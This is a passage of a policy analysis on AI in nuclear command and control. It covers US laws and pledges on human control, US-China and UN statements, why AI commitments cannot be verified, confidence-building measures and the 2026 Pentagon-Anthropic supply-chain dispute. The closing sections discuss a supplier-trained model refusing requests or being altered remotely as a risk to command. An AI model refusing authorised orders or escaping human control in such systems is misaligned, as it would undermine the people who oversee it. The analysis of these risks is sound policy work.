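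The New Republic's evidence is a contract for intelligence software, not nuclear command, so it does not show that Scharre and Depp are wrong. It does support Shanahan's worry that AI could enter nuclear assessments through ordinary intelligence tools.

The boundary between nuclear command and other military systems is also becoming less clear. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy to speed up AI adoption across all military functions (Machi, 2026, *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, notes that the Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to a single command network for all its forces. The plan relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. Even a cautious nuclear staff that had bought no AI could then receive data processed by it.

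### American rules since 2025

The 2025 workshop found no American guidance for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command, and no method for comparing it with alternatives that do not need AI, such as changing doctrine to give the president more time.

Congress had already stated a general principle in section 1638 of the defence authorisation law for 2025, which says that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the rule that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear order. Few officials would disagree, but the principle does not help them decide whether a warning algorithm's error rate is low enough.

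The Institute for Law & AI highlights several new provisions in the law for 2026, including a committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. They concern military AI in general. Officials could apply the assessment framework to nuclear systems, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would also create a record of AI failures and near misses. Such a record could be valuable, since NORAD had none before June 1980.

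The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A planning model could therefore choose the targets in the president's book of options without breaking the proposed law, as long as a person decided to launch. The draft also says AI should work against "adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions, which is the test a nuclear warning system needs. But the office that would have to check this faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

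None of this is law yet. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 because of the Iran war, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain after the November elections, and in early December members of Congress were still fighting over other parts of it.

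The Pentagon may revise its directive on autonomous weapons, which Michael told senators "absolutely needs updating" because of new threats and lessons from Iran. He also expects the policy to change more often than before. Frequent changes could keep the rules current with technology, but nuclear systems take decades to build, and their designers need stable requirements.

So the gap the workshop identified appears to remain. No public American rule sets how reliable an AI system must be before it takes over a nuclear task. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the Pentagon's nuclear policy office and Strategic Command help create a framework for assessing the risks, including automation bias, software flaws and damage to second-strike capability. It would be sensible to finish this framework before the new warning systems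 are in place.

### Russia, China and the others

Much less is known about the other nuclear states. Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control, but have published little about the AI in their systems. Even Vaddi, the official who was trying to reach an understanding with China on the subject, calls the way countries are integrating AI into their armed forces "a well-kept secret".

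China's pledge and its published procurement requests suggest that it is not seeking automated launch, but they contain almost no information about warning or decision support. The main question at the 2025 workshop's session on China, which included two academic specialists, was whether anything China did should change American decisions. The question matters because if a Chinese system is unreliable, copying it would make the United States less safe, however advanced it looked.

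The best public evidence on Russia is still Perimeter and the Poseidon underwater vehicle. American officials have long worried that Poseidon could cause accidental use, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who spoke alongside Vaddi. ChinaTalk's introduction to their discussion says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. That claim fits Russia's old fear of losing its leaders in a first strike, but it is not evidence of what Russia has built with modern AI.

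India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel have disclosed even less. The number of AI programmes outsiders can find in each of the nine states mostly reflects how open that state is, so it would be a misleading way to rank them. The United States would come first and North Korea last, even though Horowitz's theory suggests that North Korea is more likely to act recklessly.

### The human in the loop

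American promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons began as a minor addition to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In 2021 a national commission on AI had recommended limits on using AI in decisions to fire nuclear weapons. McGuire, who had worked for the commission, then suggested at the White House that the government adopt this idea. He recalls that defence officials found it odd because they could not see why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks the commitment got into the review partly because the officials had more pressing concerns.

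The sentence commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing a president's nuclear decision and for executing it. Cotton repeated it in 2025, after President Trump returned to office. McGuire's story is a good reason to think the promise is sincere, because nobody at the Pentagon wanted to do what the promise forbade. For the same reason, the story is weak evidence that officials would keep the promise if they did want to do it.

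McGuire strongly rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3". He expects AI to spread throughout nuclear command and to be very useful in warning and detection, and he wants the limit to apply to the decision to use the weapons. He thinks that once nuclear weapons are flying, AI might make many decisions, potentially including some about further nuclear use. This is his prediction, not official policy, and it is hard to reconcile with the words "in all cases", which would also cover a second or third nuclear strike.

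Vaddi also warns that a president might approve a general option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, leaving autonomous weapons already in the region to find and attack the individual targets. A human would have made the original decision, but software would determine much of how it was carried out.

### Biden, Xi and the United Nations

The United States needed about two years to get a similar statement from China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Vaddi considers the statement a win by the standards of US-China arms control, though he would not call it an agreement. It was much narrower than the American policy because it left out the commitment on information that leads up to the decision.

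Shanahan calls the statement encouraging but nonbinding, and thinks it draws attention away from AI in the rest of nuclear command and beyond. The statement does omit those uses, but China rarely discusses its nuclear policy, and pushing for a broader text would probably have led to no statement at all.

The UN General Assembly attempted something broader in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, states maintain "human control and oversight" over their NC3 systems, including any that use AI. This would cover all seven tasks, from warning to launch.

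The General Assembly resolution received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, according to *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, this one mainly records what states without nuclear weapons want from those that have them.

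A state could vote against the resolution and still support human control. The text ties its demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear states generally dislike other countries telling them how to run their arsenals. The United States could consistently keep its own policy of human control while rejecting an international demand for one. Even so, its vote made the policy look less like a rule it wanted everyone to follow.

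A second resolution, on military AI in general, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Four of the five governments that opposed even these talks were nuclear-armed states, namely the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan neither voted against it nor abstained. A discussion that includes those five may therefore be possible, though it would lack the United States and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals.

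### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described something more specific. He said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September order from Trump tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's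 *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains.)

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional weapons. But it may be weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by passing on a recommendation. The 2024 statement also had the advantage that both governments published the same point. Without a shared text, either side could later give its own version of what the leaders said, and lower-level officials would not know what to carry out.

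The table compares the main promises with the proposed American law.

| Promise or proposal | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision | Which actions are critical, and how thoroughly a person must check the machine |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, tracking, planning, decision support, communications and network defence |
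| UN resolution, 2025 | All of NC3 | What counts as control and oversight; no nuclear state voted for it |
| Shenzhen, 2026, as Bessent described it | Military decisions made with AI | What "involved" means, and the information behind a decision; no published text |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Targeting and all the earlier tasks; not yet law |

No nuclear-armed state supports the text that covers the most tasks, and the text that Washington and Beijing both published covers the fewest. This is partly because officials such as McGuire want AI in early warning and would not sign a text that seemed to forbid it. States could allow AI in early warning and still agree, for instance, to keep one source of warning data that no AI has processed, but none of these texts includes such a promise.

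### Why nobody can check

Arms control usually depends on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical but carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from the warheads, without dismantling the missile.

Nothing similar exists for AI. A command post with a person at the final switch looks the same whether that person studies the raw radar data or approves whatever appears on the screen. The host could risk showing inspectors its code, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think current methods for examining the inside of an AI model give evidence that experts would generally accept.

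Software is also easy to change, whereas a state that breaks a missile treaty has to build missiles, which takes years and may show up on satellite images. An inspection would show only the software running that day. A state could later remove a human approval step with an update, or keep two versions and switch between them in a crisis.

Vague terms make the problem worse. According to the 2025 workshop, four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (all but Russia) had endorsed human control of nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what this meant. If they have not agreed on whether 20 seconds of human attention is enough, for example, even perfect inspectors could not tell which states were breaking the commitment.

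Unverifiable promises can cause problems even when no state cheats. Workshop participants worried that a state might assume the worst about a rival, for example that it had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. Even if this were false, the rival could have no way to prove it. The first state might then shorten or automate its own procedures, so a promise that can't be verified leaves in place one of the fears that lead to premature adoption.

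Other kinds of verification are weakening too. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Any new agreement on AI would have to start without the working relationship that regular contact under a treaty can create.

### Confidence-building measures

Because a verified ban on AI in nuclear command looks unachievable, many specialists favour confidence-building measures, which try to reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation rather than by limiting what a state may own. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that states should turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards.

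The 2025 workshop recommended that nuclear states begin by agreeing on shared terms. This is probably the right place to start, because the states whose promises appear in the table use "control", "oversight", "involved" and "in the loop" without explaining how these terms differ. Agreed definitions would not reveal anything about a state's weapons, and they would make it harder for a government to claim it had kept a promise when it had followed only the wording.

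After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel might have been useful in 1979, when Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the false American alarm. If software wrongly put some of one side's forces on alert today, that side could use the channel to explain the error before the other side drew its own conclusions.

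The channel's value depends on what information passes through it. Suppose a country's only warning sensor reports an attack, and the alarm has a 9% chance of being real, as in the earlier example. A call from the rival denying the attack should not change that figure, because a state that had attacked would deny it too. A call with details the country can check for itself, such as the time and place of a failed rocket test, should change it a good deal. Officials would have to agree in peacetime on what details they would share, and they would need lines that still worked in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project deals with keeping those lines working. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the project as focusing on the security and reliability of crisis communications.

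States could also exchange information about testing. One state might explain how it tests whether an enemy could deceive its software, without handing over the software or the results. This would help a less experienced rival avoid fielding dangerous software. The United States has an interest in Russia and China building better warning systems, even if American officials might dislike helping them, because a false alarm in Moscow could kill as many Americans as one in Colorado.

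Each state could also declare which tasks it does not use AI for. Rivals could not fully verify the declaration, but it could still have some effect inside the government that made it, because officials who wanted to use AI for one of those tasks would have to ask for a policy change, and somebody might object. The 2022 American policy already works a little like this.

These measures seem better suited to reducing overconfidence than to reducing fear of cyberattack. Shared reports of failures would help officials judge error rates more realistically, but no state would reveal in a dialogue on AI that it had a secret way into a rival's nuclear command.

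### When the supplier counts as a risk

Even a government that owns a system will find it difficult to verify if a company built the model inside it. A 2026 legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made this problem public. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

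A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

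The argument about influence applies more strongly to nuclear command, although the case was not about nuclear weapons and nothing public suggests that Claude has a role in nuclear command. A supplier can change a model through an update, withdraw it, or train it to refuse certain requests. A nuclear command system has to work whenever the president orders, so a refusal at that moment would be a failure. An enemy who broke into the supplier's systems might also be able to change or withdraw the model, which would make the company another way into nuclear command.

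The Pentagon could reduce this risk by running its own copy of a model on its own computers, so that the supplier could no longer switch it off or alter it remotely. However, the military would have to find and fix new faults itself, and it would still depend on how the company had trained the model, which current methods cannot fully reveal. If the Pentagon built its own models, it would have more control, but the models would probably be worse, since private companies lead the field. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon has looked to commercial systems for future improvements to NC3, so it cannot easily avoid these trade-offs.

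Treating the supplier's influence only as a threat could discourage useful warnings. McGuire says that Anthropic does not permanently object to fully autonomous weapons but argues that the technology is not ready yet. Anthropic may be right or wrong about that, and it also has its reputation to consider. But a buyer needs to know whether a technology is ready, and the developer usually knows more about the model's faults than anyone else. If companies conclude that warning the Pentagon about a product's limits could lose them its business, officials will hear fewer such warnings and will more easily believe that a system is ready for nuclear command when it is not.
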